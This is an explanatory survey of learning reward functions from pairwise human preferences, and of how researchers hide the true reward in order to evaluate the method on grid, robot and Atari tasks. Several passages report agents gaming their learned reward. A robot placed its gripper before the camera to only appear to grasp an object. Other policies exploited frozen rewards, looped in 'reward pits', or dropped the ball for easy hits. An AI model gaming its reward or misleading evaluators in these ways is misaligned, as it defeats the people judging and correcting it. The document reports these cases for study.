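# Learning rewards from preference comparisons when the true reward is hidden from the learner

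## How a reward is learned from pairwise comparisons

Preference-based reward learning is a machine-learning technique for inferring what people want from their choices between pairs of behaviours. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot, or reads two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. An algorithm uses many such choices to fit a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of behaviour. It fits the function so that the behaviours people preferred tend to get higher totals. A second algorithm then trains the robot or chatbot to score as highly as possible on this function.

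The technique belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a reward. Usually a programmer writes the reward function. This works for chess, where winning is easy to define, but fails for tasks like scrambling an egg, an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). People can recognise a well-scrambled egg but can't define one in terms of a robot's sensors. Lambert gives much the same reason for using comparisons for language models in *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter: telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. For chatbots, the technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

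The main attraction of learning a reward from pairwise comparisons is that it can be done even when nobody can write down the reward behind people's choices. But in that case, nobody can measure how far the fitted reward is from the real one. Researchers therefore test the method on tasks whose reward they already know. They hide that reward from the learning algorithm, then compare the algorithm's estimate with it at the end. The known reward is the *true reward*, and the algorithm's estimate of it is the *learned reward*.

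### A grid with apples and pears

In a toy task, a fruit-picking robot moves on a grid of sixteen cells, four of which hold an apple and four a pear. The robot picks the fruit in any cell it enters. An episode is one complete run of the task and lasts thirty moves, which is more than enough to visit every cell.

The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next: the robot's cell, the fruit still on the grid and the number of moves left. An *action* is a move up, down, left or right. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward* is a number attached to each move. The true reward is 1.5 for picking an apple, 1 for picking a pear and 0 for any other move. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, so a robot that picks all four apples and all four pears has a return of 4 × 1.5 + 4 × 1 = 10. No policy can get a higher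 return, so a policy that always picks all the fruit is *optimal*.

The *value* of a state is the expected return from following a given policy from that state onward. If two apples and a pear are left and the robot has time to reach them, the value under an optimal policy is 4. The robot's position can therefore matter even when it is currently earning no reward.

A *segment* is a short stretch of behaviour, recorded as states and actions without the rewards. For example, suppose segments A and B each contain three moves. In A, the robot picks two apples and crosses an empty cell. In B, it picks one pear and crosses two empty cells. A segment's *partial return* is the sum of the rewards the robot earns during it, which is 3 for A and 1 for B. A person who watches the two clips sees the fruit but not these numbers.

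### From comparisons to a policy

The first step is to choose which pairs of behaviours people will compare. The simplest option is to draw them at random from recorded behaviour, but labels cost money and many pairs provide little information about the reward. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward estimates and sent people the pairs on which those estimates disagreed most. In more recent robotics research, *CRED* (2026) varies the environment as well as the trajectories, searching for scenes in which a person's answer would narrow down the reward the most.

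The labeller marks A as better, B as better, or the two as equal, and the dataset stores this label as (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5). Christiano and colleagues also offered a "can't tell" button and discarded those labels, as did Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Chatbot labellers often have a finer scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers commonly reduce it to a plain choice before training, according to Lambert. In every version the label is relative, so one answer can be preferred even when both are wrong.

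A label by itself does not fix any number. To get from choices to rewards, the learner (the algorithm that fits the reward) needs a *preference model*, an assumption about how a reward function turns into probabilities of choosing one segment over another. The standard assumption has two parts. People judge a segment by its partial return, and they choose the higher one with a probability that follows a logistic curve. If R(A) and R(B) are the two partial returns, then

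P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

The predicted probability that the labeller prefers the option with the higher return depends only on the difference between the two returns. It is 0.5 when the returns are equal, 0.73 when they differ by 1 and 0.98 when they differ by 4, so large mistakes are possible but rare. Christiano and colleagues thought this still underestimated human error, because tired people press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. They added a 10 per cent chance that the labeller answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability from rising above 0.95.

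Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but under the formula it makes the modelled labeller almost infallible. The size of the learned rewards therefore reflects how consistent the labels are as well as how much people care about the outcome.

The learner then searches for the reward function that makes the collected labels most probable. It does so by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*, which for one pair with label (μ₁, μ₂) is

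loss = −[μ₁ log P(A preferred to B) + μ₂ log P(B preferred to A)],

with natural logarithms. The total loss is the sum over the dataset. Economists will recognise the procedure: Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that it is maximum-likelihood estimation of a binary logit model, the standard tool for analysing choices between two options. Some methods keep a whole probability distribution over possible rewards instead of a single best estimate, and update it after each answer by Bayes' rule, as *CRED* does.

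The last step is to train a policy with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, using the learned reward in place of one written by a programmer. On a small grid, value iteration can compute the value of every state to high accuracy and use those values to find the best action. In a video game, the policy is a neural network that improves over millions of frames. Some studies go through the whole sequence once, with a fixed set of labels. Others repeat it, with the improving policy supplying new segments, people labeling them, and the learner refitting the reward. Repeating the sequence matters because a better policy reaches situations that no earlier label covered.

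### The arithmetic of one label

Segments A and B have partial returns of 3 and 1. The gap is 2, so the model gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88 of being chosen. If the labeller chooses A, the loss for this pair is −log 0.88 = 0.13. If the labeller chooses B, it is −log 0.12 = 2.13. A model that gives every choice a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 either way. Compared with that, a confident prediction lowers the loss modestly when the label agrees and raises it much more when the label disagrees.

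Even the true reward does not bring the loss to zero. A labeller who followed the logistic rule exactly and judged this pair a hundred times would choose A about 88 times. The average loss under the true reward would then be 0.88 × 0.13 + 0.12 × 2.13, or about 0.37. This loss comes from noise in the labels, so no reward function can eliminate it.

The learner receives the number of apples and pears in each segment but not what they are worth, so it must estimate one weight for each fruit. Segment A has the counts (2, 0) and segment B has (0, 1), so the difference is (2, −1). Both weights start at zero, so both segments have an estimated return of zero and the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.50.

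The labeller picks A. For a reward that is linear in its features, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

step size × (1 − P) × (features of the preferred segment − features of the other),

where P is the probability the learner had given to the choice that the labeller made. With a step size of 1 this is 0.5 × (2, −1), and the weights become (1, −0.5). The estimated gap between the segments is now 2 × 1 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 2.5, so the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.92 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.08.

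The learned reward now fits the label much better, but its pear weight has the wrong sign: −0.5, when a pear is worth 1 under the true reward. This weight is consistent with the label, which recorded only that the labeller preferred two apples to one pear. Disliking pears would explain that choice as well as liking apples would. A second comparison, between one pear and no fruit, corrects the sign. The learner gives the pear only a 0.38 probability of being chosen, the labeller chooses it, and another step of the same size raises the pear weight to 0.12, which is still far from the true value.

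The learner's task in this example was also much easier because someone had already chosen what to count, apples and pears, whereas neural networks that take raw images as input are given no such list.

### Where the rule comes from

The logistic rule is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. In their model, each item has a positive score, and an item with score p beats one with score q with probability p / (p + q). Replacing the scores with exp R(A) and exp R(B) gives the formula above. In *Paired Comparisons*, a later overview of the field, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the most notable areas of application. The Elo rating in chess is closely related and uses the difference between two players' points to predict who will win.

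Psychologists reached the rule in a different way, through Roger Shepard's work on how people confuse similar stimuli (1957) and Duncan Luce's theory of choice (1959). Luce assumed that the odds of picking one option over another do not change when more options are added. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects a number of such derivations. One defines a measure of how simple a model of paired comparisons is and shows that the Bradley–Terry model is the simplest under plausible constraints.

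The formula is a sensible default for turning scores into choice probabilities because so many arguments lead to it. But those arguments don't determine what the score should be. It is a separate, more doubtful assumption that people score a segment by adding up the rewards inside it. For example, the sum ignores where each segment ends, though segment B might finish beside three apples and segment A in a bare corner. Knox and colleagues argue that people take such things into account, and propose replacing the sum with *regret*, which is how far the actions fall short of the best available ones.

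Early methods for learning from comparisons of robot behaviour also did without the logistic rule. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) described a loop in which a robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against others, and an algorithm uses the rankings to estimate each policy's return and propose a new candidate. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) reduced the number of rankings needed by choosing more carefully what to demonstrate. A couple of dozen were enough for a competent policy on two test problems, one of them a simulated cancer treatment. The expert compared whole trajectories, and the learner fitted a linear score without modelling choice probabilities, using a penalty whenever the preferred trajectory did not outscore the other by a fixed margin.

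Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), asked less of the expert, who compared two short trajectories from the same starting state, ten steps long in most of the tasks. They modeled the probability of each choice with the cumulative normal distribution, which has nearly the same S-shape as the logistic, and scored each trajectory by its closeness to what an unknown target policy would have done. Christiano and colleagues kept the short clips, dropped the shared starting state, and put each clip's summed reward, or partial return, into the logistic rule. According to Knox and colleagues, nearly all of the influential work that followed also assumed that preferences depend on partial return.

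### Keeping the true reward from the learner

Learning from comparisons is meant for tasks that have no written reward. A test of the method must therefore hide the true reward from the learner, which could otherwise skip the labels and optimise that reward directly. The experimenter still needs the true reward for scoring. Christiano and colleagues also trained a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function, so they could only have people watch and judge how well it had done. People can confirm in this way that something worked, but they can't determine whether a policy reached, for example, 80 per cent of what was possible.

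Wilson and colleagues had already hidden the true reward from the learner and used it "for evaluation only". Keeping the reward hidden takes some care. Atari games display the score on the screen, so Christiano and colleagues blacked out that area. They also stopped episodes from ending when a simulated robot fell over, since the learner could have inferred from the ending alone that falling matters.

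Experiments differ most in what the labeller has to go on.

| Arrangement | Experimenter | Labeller | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic labels | Knows the true reward | A program that computes each label from the true reward | Receives segments and labels |
| People given a task description | Knows the true reward | Has a sentence or two on what counts as good, sometimes a few minutes of play, but no reward values | Receives segments and labels |
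| People taught the reward | Knows the true reward | Has learned what each event is worth, usually with practice, but may not know the best policy | Receives segments and labels |

A program can produce synthetic labels at little cost and in any quantity. It may always choose the segment with the higher partial return, or it may choose at random with the logistic probabilities. Either way, the experimenter knows exactly how the labels arose, so any shortfall must come from the choice of pairs, the fitting or the policy training. Such an experiment cannot test whether people answer like the program. Wilson and colleagues also used a program as the labeller, but it compared trajectories with a hand-designed target policy, so the labels and the final score came from two sources. The two agreed because the target policies were close to optimal.

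Labellers who work from a task description have to use their own judgement. For Pong, Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to favour knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle and not letting it past their own. When such labels disagree with the true reward, it is hard to tell why. The description may have left something out, the labeller may have misread a two-second clip, or the labeller may value something that the score does not count.

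Teaching subjects the reward removes some of that ambiguity. Knox and colleagues translated each component of the reward into dollars, had their subjects play practice rounds, and afterwards removed the data of those who scored poorly on a comprehension test. If people who understand the reward still give labels that the partial-return model predicts badly, the most likely cause is the model. The setup is somewhat artificial, though, because someone who has just learned a table of dollar amounts may judge clips differently from someone going by their own preferences.

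### Three measures of mismatch

With the true reward in hand, an experimenter can measure the mismatch at three points.

*Label agreement* is the share of labels that favour the segment with the higher partial return under the true reward. Computing it requires a convention for ties, but no learning or probabilities. It counts every disagreement equally, whether the two segments' partial returns are close or far apart.

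The *cross-entropy of the labels under the true reward* is the loss from above, computed with the true reward instead of the learned one. It measures how well the preference model predicts people's choices when it uses the true reward. For comparison, guessing with equal probability for each option gives a loss of 0.69.

The *policy's return under the true reward* comes at the end of the process. The learner fits a reward, a policy trains on it, and the experimenter adds up what that policy earns by the true reward. Raw returns mean little across tasks, so many studies report a *normalised return*, for example

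(return of the policy − return of a random policy) / (return of an optimal policy − return of a random policy).

Knox and colleagues describe a scale on which a policy that acts at random scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1, and they count anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. However, the formula they print divides by the optimal return alone, which would not give an optimal policy exactly 1. Other studies set the scale with different reference policies.

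The three measures often do not rise and fall together. Label agreement and cross-entropy can give different verdicts even on a single pair. Suppose 70 of 100 labellers choose segment A over segment B, and the model also favours A. Agreement is 70 per cent, well above chance. But the cross-entropy is 0.7 × 0.13 + 0.3 × 2.13 = 0.73, which is worse than guessing, because the model gave A a probability of 0.88. Halving all the rewards lowers the cross-entropy to 0.61, with the same labels and the same best policy. Knox and colleagues therefore fitted a scaling factor for the reward before they compared preference models.

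Agreeing with every label does not guarantee a good policy either. After its first label, the fruit-picking learner had weights of (1, −0.5), which agreed with the only label in its dataset. A robot trained on those weights picks the four apples and avoids the pears wherever it can. Its true return is 6 out of a possible 10, and if a random policy averages 2, its normalised return is 0.5. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar problem in one set of Pong runs. The labels were correct, since they came from the game's own score, but they were all collected early in training and did not cover the behaviour that the policy developed later. The resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same volley indefinitely.

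In the driving game Enduro, where the aim is to pass other cars, people tended to reward any progress towards passing one, even before it had earned any points. Their labels matched the score less closely than synthetic labels did, yet training on them led to a higher score than training on the real reward with the same kind of algorithm. Points come too rarely for an untrained agent to learn from, and the labellers had in effect rewarded the steps towards earning them.

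Cross-entropy is no more reliable as a guide to the final return. The labels that Knox and colleagues collected had a cross-entropy of 0.62 under the partial-return model, not far below the value for random guessing. Rewards fitted with that model still gave near-optimal policies whenever the training set held at least a tenth of the 1,812 labels, though only after the team had added pairs chosen to help the model. Labels that are individually weak evidence can together produce a good policy if their errors are not all in the same direction. Conversely, two reward functions can assign identical probabilities to every label and still have different optimal policies. In tasks that can end early, adding the same amount to the reward of every step is enough to cause this.

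The return under the true reward is the measure closest to what people want from the method, but it too can miss errors in the learned reward. After the second label, the fruit-picking learner had weights of (1, 0.12). A robot trained on them picks every apple and every pear, so its normalised return is a perfect 1, even though the learned reward makes an apple worth about eight pears when the true ratio is one and a half. In a shorter episode, with time for either one apple or two pears, the robot takes the apple, worth 1.5, and leaves behind pears worth 2. For this reason, some researchers compare the learned reward function with the true one directly, without training a policy.

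## Atari games and simulated robots with the score withheld

The first methods for learning a reward from comparisons used hand-picked features, like the fruit counts in the grid example. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind replaced these features with deep neural networks and took on much harder tasks, eight with simulated robots and seven with Atari games. Each task's built-in reward function served as the true reward.

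"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared three sources of guidance: labels from human contractors, synthetic labels from a program that always picked the segment with the higher total true reward, and the true reward itself, given to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. A gap between the results with the program's labels and those with the true reward shows how much performance is lost by learning from comparisons. A gap between the results with the contractors' labels and those with the program's shows that performance changes when people make the comparisons, but not why.

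### Three processes at once

The system runs three processes in parallel. The first runs the current policy and improves it by reinforcement learning on the learned reward. The second picks pairs of segments from the policy's behaviour and shows them to the labeller as short video clips. The third refits the learned reward to the labels collected so far. None of them waits for the others, so the reward changes while the policy is training on it. The team therefore chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and had worked with changing rewards in earlier research.

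The learned reward is the average of an *ensemble* of three neural networks. Each network trains on its own random resample of the labels, so their predictions tend to differ more on behaviour that few labels cover. To choose which pairs to have labelled, the system draws ten times as many candidates as it needs and keeps those on which the networks' predictions vary most. The fitting also allows for 10 per cent of answers being random, as mentioned earlier.

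The clips last 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari. Longer clips gave the learner more information per clip but less per frame. When clips were very short, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. The team chose roughly the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length. Single frames worked badly on the robot tasks and would have needed many more comparisons to match the results from clips.

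The contractors answered a typical question in three to five seconds, so an experiment took between half an hour and five hours of their time. Questions became less frequent as training went on. For Atari, the team estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

### Leaks from the environment

The environment can reveal the goal even when the reward function is hidden. In the standard versions of some robot tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over. A learner with no labels could assign +1 to every step, and the policy would learn to keep the robot upright because falling ends the reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that the same method is enough for a high score in Breakout, where a player who stays alive keeps breaking bricks. According to the documentation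 of `imitation`, an open-source library of reward-learning algorithms, the learner only has to get the sign of the reward right in two popular test tasks (balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a mountain).

A bad algorithm can look good if its built-in bias happens to suit the task. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks, includes two in which the agent can end the episode early or continue. Each step earns a reward of +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes does well when steps earn −1 and poorly when they earn +1, regardless of what it has learned.

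Christiano and colleagues therefore removed variable-length episodes. For the robots, they replaced the early ending with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of positions, and the learner had to infer this penalty from the labels. Atari games still restarted after a loss, but the agent received no signal that it had lost a life or that the game was over. The team blacked out the score, as well as the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. The imitation library now enforces fixed episode lengths by default, and stops with an error if a user tries to train its preference-learning algorithm on episodes of varying length.

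Fixed episode lengths also avoid the problem mentioned earlier, because adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the best policy only when episodes vary in length. The good results on these tasks are therefore weak evidence of how well the method works on tasks that can end early.

The change can also distort a game. In Seaquest, a submarine shoots fish, collects divers, and must surface before its air runs out. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, made the same modifications and found that their agents never learned to surface. The penalty for dying was small, and an agent that stayed down had more time to shoot. Their best-equipped version scored about 500, against 12,400 for the same kind of algorithm trained on the true reward. Part of the shortfall came from the labels, which record which clip is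 better but not by how much. Two clips with rewards of 10 and 11 produce the same label as two with rewards of 10 and 100, so the learner had trouble learning how much more a rescued diver was worth than a dead fish.

The standard robot rewards penalise large torques, the turning forces at a robot's joints, but nobody can see torque in a video clip. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty so that labellers wouldn't be marked down for missing something they couldn't see. This made the comparison fairer, but it also made the tasks easier than real ones, where people often care about things a video doesn't show.

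Some information remains even after these changes. Burda and colleagues trained agents with no reward and no end-of-episode signal, only a bonus for reaching outcomes that the agents could not predict. In one version, the agents collected more points than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. The researchers suggest that designers lay out games so that exploring leads the player through the task. Beating a random policy at Atari is therefore weak evidence that the labels conveyed the goal. It is better to compare runs trained on human labels with runs trained on synthetic labels, because both use the same environment.

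### Contractors against a program

On the robot tasks, training with 700 labels nearly matched training on the true reward, although progress was less steady. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the policies did slightly better than with the true reward. The likely reason is *reward shaping*, which means rewarding steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. The learned reward was positive for behaviour that usually came just before high reward, so the policies got more feedback to learn from.

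Human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient, depending on the robot. In the worst case, 700 answers from people were as useful as about 350 from the program. This makes a program an attractive substitute for people, and robotics researchers still use one. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) ran their main simulated experiments with a scripted labeller that compared segments by the hidden true reward.

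The human labels did much better than synthetic ones on Ant, a four-legged robot that should run to the right. The contractors followed instructions to put standing upright first and use speed as a tie-breaker. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. Much of the result seems due to the instructions, which ranked clips differently from the true reward and happened to be easier to learn from.

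The Atari games were harder than the simulated robots. Even agents trained on synthetic labels never matched those trained on the true reward in Space Invaders and Breakout, though they came close in BeamRider and Pong with only 3,300 labels. In most games, 5,500 human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels sometimes did worse because people made mistakes, different contractors labelled the same run inconsistently, and contractors worked at uneven rates, which bunched the labels in a few stretches of training.

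In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colours. The policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, while one trained on synthetic labels eventually performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. The team guessed that clips of under two seconds are confusing in this game. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback*, a blog post about the same research, that the system "failed to work at all" in games like Qbert and Breakout.

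In Enduro, by contrast, the contractors rewarded progress towards passing a car, and their labels worked better than either synthetic labels or the true reward.

In these comparisons between people and the program, each human-label curve comes from a single run, while the other curves average five runs for the robots and three for Atari. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs, so a small gap may be due to chance. For two of the robots, Reacher and Cheetah, the "human" labels came from one of the authors, who knew how the algorithm worked. An independent open-source reproduction, *learning from human preferences*, trained one agent to play Pong from synthetic labels and another to keep level with other cars in Enduro from human labels. These results support the method, but they don't compare the two kinds of labels on the same task.

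### Taking the system apart

Christiano and colleagues also removed or changed one part of the system at a time, using synthetic labels throughout. Choosing questions by disagreement had mixed results, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Ibarz and colleagues later dropped this method because they found that it gave no improvement and made fitting the reward slower.

Another test replaced comparisons with numerical scores, giving the learner the total true reward of each clip. On the robot tasks, scores worked much worse than comparisons, even though a score contains more information than a choice. The size of the rewards varied widely, which made them hard to predict, while a comparison only requires getting the order right. In Atari, where the team had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

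The most important result came from collecting all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced the endless volleys described earlier. Leike and colleagues explain that the policy keeps exploring after the labels stop, so the learned reward has to predict the value of situations that no labeller has judged. Some of these predictions are too high, and reinforcement learning then steers the policy towards those situations because their predicted reward is greatest.

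In a harsher version of this test, Ibarz and colleagues took the learned reward from the end of a successful run, with labels from every stage of training, froze it and used it to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. During the original run, labellers could mark down such exploits as soon as they became common. A frozen reward can't be corrected this way, which is a serious problem for methods that learn from fixed datasets, such as *OPRIDE* (2026), whose evaluation included human labels on five Atari games.

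### When shaping backfires

Ibarz and colleagues again compared human labels with synthetic labels from the program, in nine Atari games. Their agents first imitated recordings of an expert player and then learned from up to 6,800 labels. Human labels did better than synthetic ones only in BeamRider. In most games the two did about equally well, but in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong the human labels were clearly worse.

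The researchers plotted the learned reward against the true reward over short and long stretches of play. With synthetic labels, the two lined up reasonably well in most games. The plots were more informative than the training loss, which in Enduro stayed at more than four times its theoretical minimum even though the agent played well. Enduro gives points continuously according to speed, so the labeling program often preferred one of two nearly identical clips. The learned reward didn't capture these tiny differences, but it did capture the crashes, which mattered far more.

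To measure the effect of mistakes, the team corrupted synthetic labels at random. The contractors' error rate was between 5 and 10 per cent, and errors at that rate did little damage except in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes therefore can't explain most of the gap in Breakout and Pong. In those games, the contractors had cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the resulting reward sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball and get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors had punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

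The same habit helped in Enduro. People reward what looks like progress, which seems to work only if the agent can't keep collecting that reward without reaching the goal. In Enduro, an agent that keeps gaining on other cars will eventually pass some of them, but in Pong it can keep hitting the ball forever without scoring. Ibarz and colleagues found that contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. These labels created "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless moves instead of exploring.

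The advantage in Enduro also depended on the algorithm that trained the policy. Christiano and colleagues used a version of A3C, a policy-gradient method, while Ibarz and colleagues used DQN, which learns the value of each action and reuses stored experience. The table shows approximate game scores from synthetic labels without expert recordings.

| Game | DQN, 6,800 labels (Ibarz and colleagues) | A3C, 5,500 labels (Christiano and colleagues) |
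|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 |

The two systems differ in other ways, including the number of labels, but the largest gaps probably come more from the policy training than from the labels. With DQN, synthetic labels were enough to learn Enduro. The contractors' shaping had compensated for the other algorithm's poor exploration, and DQN could learn the game without it.

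### What the contractors knew

Contractors labelling Atari clips were instructed to play the game for five minutes first. Their instructions then listed good and bad events, with little indication of their relative value. The Seaquest instructions described shooting fish as good and included a direction to pick up divers, but gave labellers no guidance on choosing between a clip of each.

If the labeller picks the fish but the true reward is higher for the diver, the label alone doesn't show whether the labeller misunderstood, made a careless error or had a different view of the task. Ibarz and colleagues corrupted synthetic labels at random in their tests, which shows how much damage careless errors would do, but misunderstandings and differences of opinion push many labels in the same direction.

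A labeller who fully understands the goal can also misjudge a clip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post on the joint research, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place its gripper in front of the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

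The instructions also steered contractors towards answers that suited the algorithm. Contractors had to choose the clip in which "better things happen", judge only what they saw in it, and ignore how the agent had got into that situation. This is close to asking them to compare the clips' partial returns, so the experiments can't show whether people would judge clips this way without these instructions.

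The final scores also don't measure how often the contractors and the program disagreed. Each policy generated its own clips as it trained, so the two kinds of labeller were soon judging different behaviour. Measuring their disagreement directly requires giving both the same clips.

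## A walking robot judged by a crowd and by its reward function

Few researchers have had people and a program label the same clips, because most collect few or no human labels. They use synthetic labels, usually from a program that always prefers the clip with the higher partial return. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) use only such labels, although the method is meant to learn more from each human answer.

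The main reason is that testing with real people takes too long, as Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for comparing preference-learning algorithms on simulated robots. One of their budgets for learning a robot-arm task is 10,000 answers. With that budget, ten runs with each of six labellers, as in their benchmark, would take 600,000 answers. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per answer, so at their speed, testing one algorithm on one task would take 500 to 830 hours.

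But a program that always prefers the behaviour with the higher total reward is an unrealistic substitute for a person, so Lee and colleagues built labellers that make mistakes.

### Simulated labellers with built-in faults

B-Pref starts from a perfect labeller and changes one thing at a time. In the table, R(A) is the partial return of segment A under the true reward. R_γ(A) is the same sum with more weight on later steps:

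R_γ(A) = Σ γ^(H − t) r_t,

where H is the number of steps in the segment, r_t is the true reward at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1.

| Simulated labeller | Rule for segments A and B | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Prefers A if R(A) > R(B), otherwise B | none |
| Random | Prefers A with probability exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))) | β = 1 |
| Short-sighted | Prefers A if R_γ(A) > R_γ(B), otherwise B | γ = 0.9 |
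| Mistaken | Chooses like the perfect labeller, then flips the label with probability ε | ε = 0.1 |
| Skipping | Gives no label if R(A) and R(B) are both below a threshold | a tenth of an average segment's return |
| Tying | Answers (0.5, 0.5) if R(A) and R(B) differ by less than a threshold | a tenth of an average segment's return |

The random labeller follows the logistic rule, with β controlling its consistency. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches the perfect labeller. The short-sighted labeller almost ignores the beginning of a clip. In a 50-step clip, the last 20 steps carry 88 per cent of the total weight. The thresholds for skipping and tying depend on the reward the current policy gets, so they rise as the robot improves.

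Lee and colleagues tested an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method alongside PEBBLE, which lets the robot explore before it receives any labels and recalculates the rewards of all its past experience whenever the learned reward changes. Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tying labellers, but often did poorly with the random and mistaken ones. On Quadruped, a four-legged robot, the skipping and tying labellers led to better policies than the perfect one. This is probably because the perfect labeller picks a winner however small the difference, so the learner is trained to fit differences that hardly matter.

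Random and mistaken labels do different kinds of damage. Cao and colleagues point out that a random labeller errs mostly on close calls, while a mistaken one gets obvious cases wrong just as often, producing labels that no reward function can fit. In their test, a robot arm trained on the true reward pressed a button in 100 per cent of attempts. With an existing algorithm, it succeeded in 16 per cent of attempts when 10 per cent of labels were flipped, and in 2 per cent when 15 per cent were flipped. In most of the Atari games that Ibarz and colleagues tested, training tolerated an error rate of about 10 per cent, so the damage depends heavily on the task and the algorithm.

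Lee and colleagues chose the settings in the table themselves, and they acknowledge that no single fault may match real behaviour. A bigger limitation is that every one of these labellers starts from the true reward and then distorts or withholds the answer, so none represents a person with a different idea of what the robot should do. Researchers still use these faults, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts all five to a setting in which people judge one clip at a time.

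### Fifty people for every pair

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared the perfect labeller with a large crowd. The team, at Apple, trained Walker, a simulated two-legged robot that moves in two dimensions, to stand, walk and run.

The true reward for each task is a formula that comes with the simulator. Cao and colleagues write out the one for walking:

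reward = posture × (5 × speed + 1) / 6.

Posture is a score between 0 and 1 for how high and how upright the torso is. Speed is the forward speed in metres per second, capped at 1. A robot with perfect posture therefore earns 1/6 per step for standing still and 1 for either walking at one metre per second or running at five. The standing task uses the posture score alone, and the running task has a target speed of eight metres per second.

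Each person in the crowd read a description of the task, but not these formulas, then watched two clips and chose the better example. They could also answer "equal" or "cannot tell". Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. In total, 2,033 people in 46 countries gave about 280,000 judgements.

Each policy trained for 500,000 steps. Labelling took place in ten rounds, one every 20,000 steps, with the last at step 190,000. The crowd judged 200 pairs in each round, but the learner received only 100 of those labels, the same number as a learner with synthetic labels. The team repeated the training ten times, with a different random selection of the crowd's labels each time. They also trained a reference policy directly on the true reward. A normalised return of 1 means that a policy matched the reference policy's return at the same stage of training.

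The first round allows the cleanest comparison. The robot had not yet received any information about its task, so the team could use the same 200 pairs for all three tasks and both kinds of labeller. They dropped 27 pairs that the crowd could not judge.

| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first-round labels on which crowd and program matched | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Return after the first round, human labels | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
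| Return after the first round, synthetic labels | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average return after the last round, human labels | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Average return after the last round, synthetic labels | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

After one round of labels and 20,000 more steps of training, the crowd's policies were ahead on all three tasks. The score of 1.01 for running means only that the robot did as well as a reference policy that had barely started to learn. But averaged over the first 190,000 steps, crowd and synthetic labels gave returns within 0.02 of each other on every task. After the last round, the policies trained on synthetic labels were ahead, most of all on standing.

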